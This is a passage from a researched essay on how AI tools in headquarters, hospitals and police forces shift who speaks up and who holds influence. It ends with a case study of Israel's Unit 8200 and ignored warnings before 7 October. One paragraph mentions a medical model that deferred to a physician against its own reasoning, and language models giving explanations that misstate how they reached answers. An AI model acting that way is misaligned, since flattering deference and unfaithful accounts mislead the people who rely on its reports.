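Rank also affects wording. In a study hosted by NASA, Fischer found that captains were more likely than first officers to specify the action they wanted. When first officers planned to do something themselves, they checked that the captain agreed 57 per cent of the time, while captains simply announced their own actions 91 per cent of the time. Hints are safer for the speaker but easier to miss. On TWA 514, which crashed after flying at an unsafe altitude, the first officer remarked, "I hate the altitude jumping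 around". The captain, who was looking for the ground, didn't respond. An army captain on a brigade staff who says that the northern bridge is "worth keeping an eye on" may believe afterwards that he objected to the plan.

A widely repeated statistic about aircraft accidents doesn't separate first officers who were reluctant to contradict the captain from those who stayed silent because they hadn't noticed the error. HuffPost Canada gives a count of 37 crew-error accidents from 1978 to 1990, which it attributes to the US National Transportation Safety Board, and blames 84 per cent of them on first officers' reluctance.

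### When speaking is worth it

Greater Good Magazine's *How to Make It Safe for People to Speak Up at Work* (2023) describes a "voice calculus", a term it takes from the researchers Ethan Burris and Jim Detert. People compare the likely success and benefits of speaking up with the risks. In its simplest form, an officer speaks if

chance of changing the decision × benefit of changing it > personal cost of speaking

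Suppose a captain doubts the northern bridge. Changing the plan is worth 10 to him, and objecting means a loss of 2, in preparation and in damage to his standing. He should speak if he thinks he has more than a 20 per cent chance of changing the plan. These numbers and the ones below are illustrative.

| Situation | Chance | Expected benefit | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 30% | 3 | 2 | Speak |
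| AI backs the plan | 15% | 1.5 | 2 | Stay silent |
| AI backs the plan and halves the captain's cost | 15% | 1.5 | 1 | Speak |

The last row is optimistic, because a language model can help the captain prepare his case but can't make his section head less annoyed. If preparation is half of the original burden, halving it reduces the total from 2 to 1.5, which only equals the benefit of speaking. Preparation must make up more than half of the burden for this help to get him to speak up again. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, the outcomes people feared all concerned others' reactions, not the work of preparing an argument. Preparation presumably matters more to an officer with a few hours before a briefing, but the burden could still outweigh the benefit.

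Whether the captain speaks up depends on how likely he thinks he is to change the decision, even if his estimate is wrong. If his commander resembles the national security professionals who gave little weight to any advice, the software's support for the commander may hardly affect the decision, but the captain might still assume that he has no chance against them both. Fear can distort his estimate further. Milliken and colleagues note that frightened people recall bad outcomes more easily and so overestimate how likely they are.

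The model also explains why a pilot might stay silent on ordinary flights but speak up in an emergency. If changing the decision is worth 100 to him because his own life depends on it, even a 3 per cent chance of changing it outweighs a penalty of 2 for speaking up. A staff officer usually plans an advance that other people will carry out. He may care a great deal about them, but his own life doesn't depend on the plan.

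Several officers can each make a sensible choice and still produce a bad result. Suppose three captains doubt the bridge. One captain objecting alone has a 15 per cent chance of changing the plan, but if all three object, the chance rises to 40 per cent. Each would speak if he knew the others would. Because none of them knows this, all three stay silent, and each takes the others' silence as a sign that the bridge is probably fine.

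### Arguing with a document that nobody wrote

Nobody has measured whether an AI's support halves an objector's chances, but there are reasons to expect it to reduce them somewhat. One is the rule about having solid data. A captain could once set his doubt about a bridge against another officer's opinion. If the plan comes with an AI-drafted estimate containing movement times, fuel figures and a risk table, his doubt looks weak by comparison, even if nobody has checked the table. He may decide he needs an equally detailed case before he can say anything, although he only needs to point out the one line that is wrong.

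The captain may also have nobody to ask. If an officer had written the estimate herself, he could mention his doubt to her privately and she could correct the estimate before the briefing. An officer who only ran a prompt may know no more than he does, so he has to raise his doubt in public or drop it. A commander who asks about the assumption at the briefing gets no answer either. The lack of an answer should count against the plan, but with two hours left the staff may keep the document because it is the only one they have.

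Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quotes Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write a paper on how language models make people's thinking more alike, as saying that using them "washes away signals about who the author is". Officers normally read a paragraph on bridges differently depending on whether it came from an engineer or from a lieutenant in his first week. When both paragraphs are in the same prose, an officer who would have questioned the lieutenant may hold back in case the engineer wrote it.

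The time for objecting can shrink as well. At Fort Polk, the staff had a draft order half an hour after a twenty-minute talk. An officer needs time to notice a problem, check it and find out whether anyone agrees with him. If the order goes out early, subordinate units start to act on it, and with each hour a change becomes harder and less likely. A commander could avoid this by giving the staff the saved hours to criticize the draft, but he could equally use them to start the next plan.

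Some officers will stay silent because they haven't read the AI's estimate closely enough to doubt it. Defense One also reports research from Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time scrutinising the results and followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". Encouraging an officer to speak up achieves nothing if he has only skimmed the estimate and has no doubts to raise, yet to the commander he looks the same as the captain who is afraid.

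### Blaming the software

AI may also make some objections easier to raise. Doubts about someone's competence were the concern people most often kept from their bosses, and many feared embarrassing a colleague. An officer can say that the tool has put the bridge in the wrong place without accusing anyone. The section chiefs at Fort Polk corrected the tools' mistakes, and probably nobody resented them for it, whereas correcting a major's arithmetic that often might have been awkward.

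This protection probably lasts only while people see the text as the software's work. Once the chief of staff has endorsed the estimate, an officer who criticises it also implies that the chief missed the error. If the model recommended the northern road because the prompt mentioned the commander's preference, then criticising the recommendation means criticising the commander's idea. The officer who typed the prompt may take offence too.

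So the same error could be less risky to raise at ten in the evening, when it is in a machine's draft, than at eight the next morning, when it is in the commander's plan. A junior officer who wants the protection of criticizing software rather than a superior should object early. He can't do that if the tool sends its draft straight to the operations officer's screen without showing it to him first.

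### An experiment worth running

None of the studies described so far pits a subordinate against both a leader and an AI. The murder mystery could be adapted to do this. The leader would name a suspect at the start, and one subordinate would hold a clue that clears him. Some leaders would have no support, some would have a supporting analysis written by a human, and some would have the same text labelled as an AI's. The human analysis is needed as a comparison because any second supporter, human or AI, might silence a subordinate.

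Half of the subordinates would also get a language model to help them prepare. The researchers would record whether each subordinate mentioned the clue, how long he took, and whether he stated it plainly or hinted. They would ask him privately beforehand whether he doubted the leader's choice of suspect, so that they could distinguish officers who kept their doubts to themselves from officers who had none.

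If officers speak up less under the AI label than under the human one, the software itself is suppressing dissent. If both labels reduce speaking up equally, the problem is being outnumbered, which a headquarters would have had before AI. Staff colleges could run the test with officers of different ranks, although a captain who will never work for the major across the table has less to lose by disagreeing than he would in a brigade.

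## Who gains and loses standing when analytic technology arrives

Researchers have spent months or years in hospitals, police forces, a court and a sales organisation, watching who asks whom for advice after new software arrives. Studies this long can show whom a boss consults a year later, which an afternoon's experiment can't. None of them took place in a military headquarters.

### One scanner, two hospitals

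In the early 1980s, two American hospitals began using the same type of CT scanner, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays. Barley (1986), in *Technology as an Occasion for Structuring*, studied how the scanner changed relations between radiologists, the doctors who interpret the images, and technologists, who take them. Radiologists had always been in charge because only they had the right to say what an image showed. But the scanner also required computer skills, which a technologist might well have before a radiologist did.

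Barley observed both departments for about a year. At Suburban, the technologists knew more about CT than most of the radiologists. The radiologists found it awkward to depend on their subordinates, so they spent less time at the scanner, and the technologists took over many routine decisions. Urban's technologists had less experience with CT, and its radiologists gave them detailed instructions and kept more of the decisions.

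The scanner alone can't explain the difference, because both hospitals had the same one. The hospitals differed in who understood the scanner when it arrived and in how the two groups treated each other afterwards. *Same technology, different outcome?* (2010) has since re-analysed Barley's data and reinterpreted the result, so his explanation is open to dispute. It also cites several other studies that found similar organisations changing in very different ways after adopting the same technology.

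Two brigades with the same software could similarly differ in who controls the analysis. If a lieutenant knows the display far better than the operations officer does, the operations officer may tire of asking for help and stop coming to the screen. The lieutenant then decides which reports to hide and how far back to search, although nobody has given him that authority. In a brigade where the operations officer learned the system first, the lieutenant may only operate it as instructed.

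### From the back office to the management meeting

Intelligence officers at Dutch police stations were office workers with little status who looked things up in databases for their colleagues. For *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg and colleagues followed a department of about 15 of them from October 2016 to April 2019. The department's new job was to pass on forecasts from a program called the Crime Anticipation System.

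The system divides the country into small squares and estimates a week ahead where and when burglaries and other common crimes are most likely. Police managers were meant to use the forecasts to decide where to send patrols, but they didn't want to deal with the software. "You lost me at http," one of them told an intelligence officer.

At first the officers copied everything out, which took 168 selections from a drop-down menu. The managers had little use for the resulting list, which was long and gave no reasons. So the officers asked the data scientists who had built the system for a tool that would show why a square had turned red. The data scientists said the calculation was too complex for that and showed them a list of the variables instead.

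This is a strange answer, because the system used logistic regression, one of the more transparent methods in statistics. In its ordinary form, logistic regression adds up the evidence about a square:

log-odds of a crime = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a crime to the chance of no crime. Each x is a fact about the square, such as the number of burglaries in the last two weeks, and each b is the weight the system has learned for that fact. Anyone with the weights can see which terms are largest for a particular square. This wouldn't explain what causes the burglaries, and the terms are hard to interpret when the facts overlap, but it would have answered a good part of the officers' question. Some of the mystery may therefore have come from the organisation rather than the mathematics, since the data scientists worked in a different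 building and met the officers about twice a year.

The officers knew how to search the police records, and there they found an apparent flaw in the system. When people came home from work to find a burglary, the report gave a range of times, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers worked out that the system used only the start of the range, which made burglary look like a morning crime. They suggested a different calculation, and the data scientists replied that their own was the "only scientifically proven method".

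The intelligence officers had more success with the managers, who told them to provide as little as possible. They cut the predicted times from an average of 28 to five, and the predicted places from 56 to two. They deleted forecasts that made no sense to them and added details such as old locks or possible suspects. The managers much preferred the edited forecasts. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent in a year, the station won a national award, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. They also gave the intelligence officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Waardenburg and colleagues point out that the fall could have had other causes, such as criminals moving from burglary to cybercrime.

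By the end of the study, the officers had largely stopped relying on the forecasts. They had their IT desk build an Excel tool that showed only past crimes. They decided for themselves where the problems were, then compared their conclusions with the system's output. They kept these choices from the managers, as the head of the department said they should. The managers looked at their phones during the presentations and generally followed the recommendation on the single slide.

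So the managers credited an algorithm while following the judgement of people who, a few years earlier, had only looked things up for them. That judgement may have been good, since the officers knew the area and used sources that the system lacked, but the study doesn't measure whose forecasts were more accurate. The managers couldn't have compared them either, because the slide didn't show where its content came from. The final check against the system was also close to using analysis to legitimate a recommendation the officers had already made. If they kept their recommendation when the system disagreed, they learned very little when it agreed.

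Someone can exercise this hidden discretion before the software has produced anything. *Towards a Sedimentology of Information Infrastructures* describes a police data operator called Alexandra, who entered officers' paper reports into a mapping system in 2010. Some reports gave only "susp." as the details, and she chose "Theft" from the system's list of offences. Anyone who later used the map to study theft would presumably have counted it. A sergeant who must record a blurred vehicle as either a tank or a truck makes much the same choice, and the intelligence officer's slide may later show the total as enemy strength. Egbert and Leese spent three years with German and Swiss police for *Criminal Futures* and found that a prediction must also go through several steps of translation before it affects police work.

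### Salespeople who pretended to comply

The Dutch officers gained standing by hiding how little they used an algorithm, but a group of salespeople who tried something similar lost standing. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) is a study of a sales organisation whose staff relied on personal contact and strong relationships to understand their customers. When technologists introduced an algorithm that analysed large amounts of customer data, the salespeople disliked the change but didn't fight it. They pretended to go along with it and tried to carry on as before.

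The technologists, meanwhile, kept presenting the algorithm favourably. The salespeople's apparent cooperation made this easier, and the promotion encouraged them to pretend more. The organisation eventually adopted the technology in full, and the model's predictions replaced personal knowledge as the accepted way to understand a customer. The salespeople might have done better to object openly at the start, though a study of one organisation can't show that.

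Pretending to comply is a form of silence, and it is tempting for the same reasons. A planner who distrusts the software can draw up his plan by hand, run it through the tool at the end and write "AI-supported" on the slide without annoying anyone. But after six months the chief of staff has a folder of good plans that the tool seems to have helped produce, and therefore a reason to give the planners less time.

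The Dutch intelligence officers were probably safer than the salespeople because they read the software's map for the managers, who would otherwise have had to read it themselves. The salespeople faced technologists who had their own account of how well the algorithm worked.

### Resistance in a police department and a court

Other professionals resisted more actively. In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin compared a large urban police department with a midsized criminal court. In both, supporters argued that predictive algorithms were more objective and efficient than human discretion. Police and legal professionals feared that the algorithms would erode their skills and let managers watch them more closely. Some stalled, and some made the data harder to use. Brayne and Christin conclude that the algorithms moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation,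 where people are harder to hold to account.

Officers who resent software that shows their captain where they parked aren't simply afraid of computers, and they can still welcome software that helps them find a suspect. According to Boing Boing, Brayne spent two and a half years studying the Los Angeles police and observed and interviewed more than 75 officers, who were enthusiastic about the products of Palantir, Maven's main integrator.

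The same tool can help a headquarters plan operations and judge the people who supply its data. As Maven expands into force readiness, its data will cover how many of a unit's vehicles work, which also shows how well someone has maintained them. A supply officer who knows that the division commander can see his figures as soon as he enters them may wait to enter them until the repairs are finished. Each delay is minor, but the software then calculates the length of an advance from figures that several people have timed to look better.

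### Doctors who had already made up their minds

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a detailed study of how experts treat advice from AI, and it also looks at radiologists. The researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours with 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the software's result. The result usually differed at least partly from their opinion, and it never came with an explanation.

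| Diagnosis | What the doctors had to work with | What they did when the AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Many CT images, viewable from several angles and at different contrasts | Examined the area again, and regularly changed their diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Mammograms, with under three minutes per patient on average | Took a brief look and mostly dismissed the AI's result |
| Bone age in children | One X-ray of the hand and a book of standard images | Looked at the same X-ray again, and rarely changed their answer |

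All three tools were equally opaque, and all had performed well in published tests. The lung specialists could use theirs because they could go back to the scan and check whether a marked spot was a nodule (a small growth that may be cancer) or a bit of bone. They came to depend on it, and when the AI was out of service, one of them held a case open and only reluctantly wrote her report without it. The breast specialists saw more than 100 patients a day and thought the AI's marks weren't worth the time. Lebovitz and colleagues often couldn't tell which doctors were right because they didn't have full information on what happened to the patients.

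The bone-age tool also shows how two assessments can agree on a category but differ on the estimate behind it. In published tests, the tool's classification of "normal" or "abnormal" matched the radiologists' in more than 95 per cent of cases. At the hospital, its estimate of the child's bone age roughly matched the doctor's only about a third of the time. This is possible because the normal range is wide enough to contain two quite different ages. Similarly, a supply officer and a planning tool may both rate an advance "supportable" when one estimates that the fuel will last two days and the other estimates three.

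None of these doctors lost standing to the software during the study, and seniority made little difference, since senior and junior radiologists used the tools in similar ways. They all had to form an independent opinion before consulting the software, they signed the report, and they remained responsible if it was wrong. The salespeople had no such protection. In a headquarters, the commander is the most protected, because nobody else can make the decision, while a section head is much less protected, because the commander can start reading the software's estimate before the section head's.

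Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that their findings about radiologists also apply to military experts who carry out targeted attacks, but not to work such as supply chain logistics, where mistakes have minor consequences. That exclusion is reasonable for a supermarket, but running out of fuel can strand a brigade on the wrong side of a river, so the findings should apply to its logistics officer too.

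### Data teams and the numbered sections

Marleen Huysman of VU Amsterdam co-wrote both the police study and the sales study, so they don't come from entirely separate research groups. Researchers are also more likely to write up a workplace where new software changed the hierarchy than one where it didn't, so the studies are better evidence of how standing can shift than of how often it does.

The people best placed to gain standing in a headquarters are those who run the tools for everyone else, such as the innovation officer at Fort Polk. A larger headquarters may have a data team, which doesn't clearly belong to any of the traditional numbered sections. Where the commander puts it could matter a great deal. If it works for the intelligence officer, he decides which of the software's warnings the commander sees, much as the Dutch officers did. If it works for the chief of staff, it can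 check the intelligence officer's estimates, as McNamara's analysts checked the services' proposals. If it works in a separate building and sends out a map once a week, the sections will probably delete most of what it sends.

Intelligence officers have the most to lose, because their job is finding patterns in thousands of reports and the software is good at it. But they also most resemble the lung specialists. When the software marks a vehicle as a rocket launcher, an intelligence officer can often pull up the drone image or send another drone. An officer who does this regularly has something to add to the software's answer, which gives the commander a reason to keep asking him.

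Planners may have more trouble. When a tool ranks one course of action above another, nobody can look up the right answer, so a planner is in the same position as the bone-age doctors, who could only look at the same X-ray again. He can accept or dismiss the ranking, but he will find it hard to learn from it. The operations officer's position depends on how the commander uses the tools. He gains standing if they write his orders faster, but loses it if the commander checks the state of the battle on a screen and no longer needs him to explain it.

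The data team needs these officers too. *When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) describes how developers building AI to help with hiring alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge from the system and including it, and concludes that the developers' expertise and the experts' depended on each other. If a data team needs intelligence analysts to confirm what counts as a rocket launcher, the intelligence section can ask for something in return, such as seeing the output before the commander does.

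Language models could weaken the intermediaries who interpret an algorithm's output for decision-makers. None of the algorithms in these studies wrote prose, and the police managers needed someone to explain a map of coloured squares. A commander can ask a language model a question and read the answer himself. But someone still chooses which documents and live data the model can access, and the commander is even less likely to notice that choice than to notice that a forecast is missing from a slide.

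A language model will also give reasons whenever someone asks, but those reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, as happened with the medical model that deferred to a physician against its own reasoning. Users may therefore not realize that they lack an accurate explanation. The radiologists knew that they had none, and one of the breast specialists complained that she had "no idea" what her software was thinking.

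### Rank, rotation and promotion boards

By the end of the Dutch study, an intelligence officer could say that the managers now treated his department as a partner "on the same level". A captain who runs the data team on a military staff can't reach that level, because however good his advice, he remains junior to the majors who run the main sections, and they can insist on seeing his slides first. But the Dutch officers had influence because they chose what went on a slide, which didn't require them to give orders, and a captain can do the same. His junior rank may even help him, because people don't look for power in someone who appears to be technical support.

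Rotation between posts makes a bigger difference. The Dutch officers took years to move from copying out lists to making recommendations, and they worked under managers who had time to get to know them. Army officers often stay in a staff post for only a year or two. If a captain needs a year to learn what the commander pays attention to, he has little time to use that knowledge before his successor starts again. The successor may also inherit a filter that hides certain reports without knowing that it exists.

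People who don't rotate, such as civilian employees and the contractors who maintain the software, could then gain influence. A contractor who has supported three commanders in a row may be the only person who remembers why the system ignores reports from a particular source. He may also work for the company that sells the system, which gives him a reason to present it favorably, as the technologists in the sales study did.

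Rotation also has advantages. An officer who will leave next summer can let a tool take over part of his work more easily than a salesperson who has spent twenty years getting to know customers and has a lot to defend. A newly arrived commander may also ask why the slide shows five warnings when the software produced 28.

Promotion also works differently in the two settings. A doctor who keeps changing his diagnosis to match the software's may start to look replaceable, so he has a reason to stick to his own. An intelligence officer has less reason to worry about this, since the Army will soon move him to another job anyway. His career depends on promotion boards, panels of officers who compare personnel files made up largely of superiors' evaluations. His superiors can easily write that he introduced AI planning tools across the staff. It is much harder for them to write that he persuaded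 the staff to ignore a bad forecast, because the disaster he prevented never happened.

If boards read files that way, officers have a reason to advocate for the tools and to hide any doubts about them. Those two habits reinforced each other in the sales organisation. This is a guess about incentives, and boards may well see through the enthusiasm. They may also prefer officers who have commanded troops, in which case a captain could have great influence over what a colonel sees and still not be promoted. But armed forces can choose to reward technical skill, as the rise of engineers in Israeli intelligence suggests.

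## Israel's Unit 8200: warnings from below in an AI-centred organisation

Unit 8200 intercepts communications and carries out cyber operations for Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate. It is the largest unit in the Israeli military, with around 5,000 people (TRT World, *Who is Yossi Sariel, the Israeli spymaster who quit 8200 intelligence unit?*). In the ten years before October 2023, engineers became a majority in the unit, which had let junior analysts take warnings straight to senior commanders. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and allied groups attacked from Gaza and killed around 1,200 people, by Israel's count (Connor, 2025, *Israel fires senior officers over October 7 'failure'*). The attack surprised Israel's commanders, although a Unit 8200 analyst had warned of it for months.

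The main account of the unit's reorganisation is a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished. The Post obtained internal documents and interviewed more than a dozen people who knew the unit's systems, many of whom spoke anonymously. Most of the article is about the use of AI in the bombing of Gaza, and some critics inside the army argue that AI accelerated the death toll there. The passages on warnings rely on fewer people, sometimes only one or two.

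Unit 8200 supplies intelligence to headquarters and isn't a commander's planning staff, but its members also have ranks and careers. The dispute is about whether juniors could still get warnings to senior officers once the unit was organised around AI.

### Going over the boss's head

Low-level analysts in the unit could bypass their immediate bosses and warn senior commanders directly. Two former senior military leaders described this to the Post as a "culture of warning".

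A bypass is useful because warnings get lost on the way up. If doubtful warnings have to go through four superiors, and each passes on half of what he receives, only one in sixteen reaches the top. A bypass also lowers the social risk to the analyst. Going over a boss's head breaks one of the unwritten rules that keep office workers silent, but it is much less offensive in a unit where everybody knows that analysts may do it. However, senior commanders have to listen to more false alarms.

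### Sariel's reorganisation

Brigadier General Yossi Sariel wrote *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name during a 2019 sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington. In it, he predicted that technology could, within five years, replace 80 per cent of the intelligence analysts who specialise in foreign languages. He also wanted AI to remove the "human bottleneck" that slowed target selection. In the summer of 2020, the chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, who also believed strongly in AI, chose Sariel to lead Unit 8200, and he took command in February 2021.

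The unit intercepted far more than its analysts could read or listen to, and it had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years before Sariel arrived. One of the Post's sources gave the example of "batikh", the Arabic for watermelon, which Hamas operatives often used as a code word for a bomb. The software couldn't distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit, and analysts didn't want to go through every conversation that mentioned watermelons.

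Three people told the Post that the unit, under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, put more emphasis on engineers, cut Arabic specialists, removed several leaders it considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that didn't work on data mining. According to one person, 60 per cent of the unit's people worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, about twice the share of ten years earlier.

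If it is right, much of the change probably happened before Sariel took command. A rise from 30 to 60 per cent in ten years averages 3 percentage points a year. He had been in command for two years and eight months when Hamas attacked, so at a steady pace only about 8 of the 30 points would have come during his command. The pace may have been faster then, since the Post says the overhaul intensified after 2020.

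The removals may have affected dissent more than the hiring did. An officer who doubted an algorithm could see that the unit had removed colleagues with doubts, whatever the official reason. Former commanders were worried enough to meet about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit, but they had already left. The article doesn't say how many leaders the unit removed, or whether any of them had objected to a particular system.

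### What the systems did

The best known of these systems, the Gospel, combined the output of hundreds of predictive algorithms that searched intercepts, satellite pictures and social media for tunnels, rockets and other targets. Another, Lavender, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to a militant group. The score went up if, for example, someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones. None of these systems was a language model of the kind staffs now use to draft orders.

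The unit's language model came later. Sylvia (2025), an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute in London, describes a system similar to ChatGPT that the unit is understood to have trained on Palestinians' intercepted Arabic conversations. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* lists an Arabic chatbot among the innovations of the 18 months after the attack. The events of 2023 are therefore evidence about an organisation that trusted algorithms, but they can't show how a sergeant would dispute a chatbot's output.

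The older systems were also better suited to finding targets than to working out what Hamas meant to do. Kohavi boasted that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and the machine produced 100 a day. In *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Hanauer and Connell (2024) point out that Israel knew a great deal about Hamas's bases, tunnels and launch sites. That knowledge helped the air force decide where to bomb, but it showed little about what Hamas's leaders planned or when they would act.

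### Findings with no author

Senior commanders received daily intelligence reports on potential targets that didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. An analyst could click on a prediction and see the information behind it, but the commanders saw only the result. "Everything was treated as the same," one former senior official told the Post. He wasn't sure even the person who prepared the report knew the difference.

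Suppose, with invented figures, that the unit's linguists are right 90 per cent of the time and its software 70 per cent, and that a report contains equal numbers of findings from each. A commander who can't tell which findings came from the software can only treat every finding as 80 per cent likely to be right. He then trusts the software too much and the linguists too little, and he can't correct this however sceptical of AI he is.

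The software made mistakes that a label might have helped him catch. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language systems failed to understand important slang. Two people said one audited program was less accurate than a human officer would have been.

Draft orders written by a language model lose provenance in the same way, but this happened years earlier with much simpler software. The Post describes the problem in reports about targets, however, and none of its sources claimed that an unlabelled machine finding had reassured anyone about Hamas's intentions. The flaw is therefore a poor explanation for the surprise of 7 October.

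### The analyst who saw the plan

The two former military leaders told the Post that an experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaking through the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. The article doesn't identify her, but she is almost certainly the noncommissioned officer whom the Israeli press calls V, or Vav, after her initial in Hebrew.

The plan was a 40-page document that the Israeli army code-named Jericho Wall. According to Efrat (2026) in *Oct. 7*, a personal blog that relies on Ynet's reporting, V translated it into Hebrew herself. She then compared it with what Hamas's fighters were practising. On 6 July 2023 she sent an email titled "Death in a Kibbutz, at Any Cost". According to Israel National News' *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*, the email described a late-May exercise in which two companies of the Nukhba,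 Hamas's elite force, captured a mock kibbutz and raised their flag over its synagogue.

On 19 September the unit issued a dossier on Hamas's preparations for a large-scale invasion. V then wrote in another email that "the sword is coming", an allusion to the watchman in the Book of Ezekiel, who must sound the horn when he sees the enemy. She added that intelligence might not give enough notice to prevent the attack, and that the recipients should start planning how to deal with it.

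Junior people often soften a warning until the boss can miss it, as first officers in airliners do. V instead put hers in writing, said what she thought would happen and suggested what to do. But army sources said in July 2024 that the information in her email had not reached the head of military intelligence or the chief of staff, according to The Jerusalem Post's *La advertencia del 7 de octubre de un oficial de inteligencia*.

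One recipient was Lieutenant Colonel Aryeh Amidror, the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border. He had called her scenario "completely imaginary", according to Fabian's *Lt. Col. Aryeh Amidror named as Gaza Division intel officer*. The army announced his dismissal in November 2025, and he challenged it in court.

Amidror disputes this portrayal. Ynet's *Targeted killing* describes court documents in which he says that he himself had ordered the analysis of Hamas's exercises, and that the hostile-looking emails came from an early discussion, before V's full findings had circulated. He also wrote to her that there seemed to be "quite a lot of gold here to mine". He says he arranged a discussion to challenge the division's assumptions about a raid, but Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* notes that he did not invite V. He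 may sincerely have thought that he was encouraging dissent, but V had no chance to answer questions about her work or hear the objections to it.

### The case for blaming AI

Two former senior commanders told the Post that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason the attack caught Israel off guard. They said the intelligence department gave too much weight to technological findings and made it hard for analysts to warn senior commanders. One former military leader called it "an AI factory" in which machines had replaced people. Ben Caspit, an Israeli journalist who has interviewed every living commander of the unit for a book, agreed with them on the record.

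The best official support comes from Roni Numa, a retired major general who leads the army's investigation into how it handled Jericho Wall. In 2026 he said he was "very shocked" to learn that serious people in the units had believed speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and its culture, according to Israel National News. This fits the Post's report that the unit cut Arabic specialists. His account also carries weight because he had access to the army's files and no apparent stake in the unit's old quarrels, whereas former commanders may resent what a successor did to their unit.

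Fewer Arabic speakers could mean fewer people able to notice that a drill was unusual. According to Efrat, V warned just before the attack that about 90 per cent of the material had received only a preliminary listen, probably because of staff shortages. If that is accurate, the unit was seriously short of people to review its material. But the figure comes from a blog's summary of a news report. Good transcription software might also have helped with such a backlog.

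The army responded to the Post's criticism by saying that claims that its use of AI endangers lives were "off the mark", and that the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that the tools don't make decisions autonomously and that an officer has to approve each recommendation. The Jerusalem Post reports the same reply. Neither the army nor the official addressed whether analysts could still reach senior commanders, and Sariel declined to comment.

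The requirement for human approval also appears to have weakened during the war. Two people told the Post that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and reduced this to one when the war began. An intelligence officer said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the predictions. These accounts are a reason not to treat a formal sign-off as proof that somebody checked. They describe events after 7 October, so they don't help explain why the attack came as a surprise.

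### Warnings that had nothing to do with AI

Hanauer and Connell blame leadership. Israel's politicians, generals and many of its intelligence officers believed that Hamas wanted economic calm in Gaza and couldn't mount a large attack. Israelis call such a fixed assumption a *conceptzia*, a term that comes from the inquiry into the 1973 war. Before that war, Aman, which had no AI then, had ample evidence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. It explained the evidence away because it believed that Egypt wouldn't fight without a stronger air force.

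In 2023, officers dismissed warnings of quite different kinds:

| Source of the warning | What it reported | What superiors made of it |
|---|---|---|
| V and colleagues in Unit 8200 | Elite Hamas battalions practising the capture of kibbutzim | Imaginary, or not worth passing up |
| Soldiers watching the border | Near-daily drills, drones, and people studying the fence | Exercises for show |
| A human source in Gaza | An attack in the week after Yom Kippur | Unimportant unless more intelligence confirmed it |
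| Signals intelligence, about six hours before the attack | Dozens of Hamas members switching on Israeli SIM cards | Probably another exercise |

AI is hardest to blame in the case of the border observers, because no algorithm came between them and their superiors. They were mostly young women who watched the fence and reported what they saw. Efrat quotes Israeli television testimony that one senior commander threatened to put them on trial if they kept bothering him. The Russian news site The Insider reports that Amidror also set aside reports from observers at the Nahal Oz base. If so, he discounted both V's warning and theirs, and a dislike of human analysis in Unit 8200 can't explain his response to the observers. Hanauer and Connell point to Aman's rigid hierarchy and its low regard for women's contributions.

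They do criticise Israel's reliance on technology, but mostly on equipment such as the sensors in the border wall, which Hamas quickly disabled. They also describe cuts to intelligence gathering that had other causes. In 2021, the year Sariel took command, intelligence officials reduced the number of people covering Gaza and stopped collecting there at night and at weekends, because Iran and other threats seemed more urgent. Hamas later attacked at 6.29 on a Saturday morning. The unit had also stopped listening to Hamas's walkie-talkies because doing so seemed a waste of effort. Confidence in AI may have made such cuts easier to accept, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

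A more ordinary failure came on the eve of the attack. Soldiers at a Unit 8200 base learned that Hamas members had dismantled weapons stores and were moving in a way that looked operational. According to i24NEWS's *Une alerte critique reçue par l'unité 8200 la veille de l’attaque*, the soldiers should have telephoned the Gaza Division but only sent an email, which nobody there read because it was the Friday before a holiday.

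### What a meeting might have achieved

Even if the reorganisation closed the old route to the top and denied V a meeting she would otherwise have got, she would still have had to persuade people who already knew about the plan. Hanauer and Connell report that the commanders of Aman and of Southern Command, which covers Gaza, heard a briefing on Jericho Wall in May 2022. According to Ynet, at a General Staff meeting that July, the head of the Operations Division ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nothing came of the order.

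Israel may have had the plan for even longer. Ynet's *Jericho Wall* reports that Israeli intelligence first uncovered it in 2018, although JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* says the intelligence directorate obtained it in 2022. If the earlier date is right, Israel had failed to act on the plan for at least two years before Sariel took command.

But V had new evidence that Hamas was practising the plan, which senior officers had set aside because they thought Hamas couldn't carry it out. Some of the people who most needed to know about the plan had never heard of it. Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, says he learned of it only after the war had begun. Ynet's *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan* reports the same of the general who then headed the Operations Division. Speaking directly to either man might have been more effective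 than sending another email to the Gaza Division.

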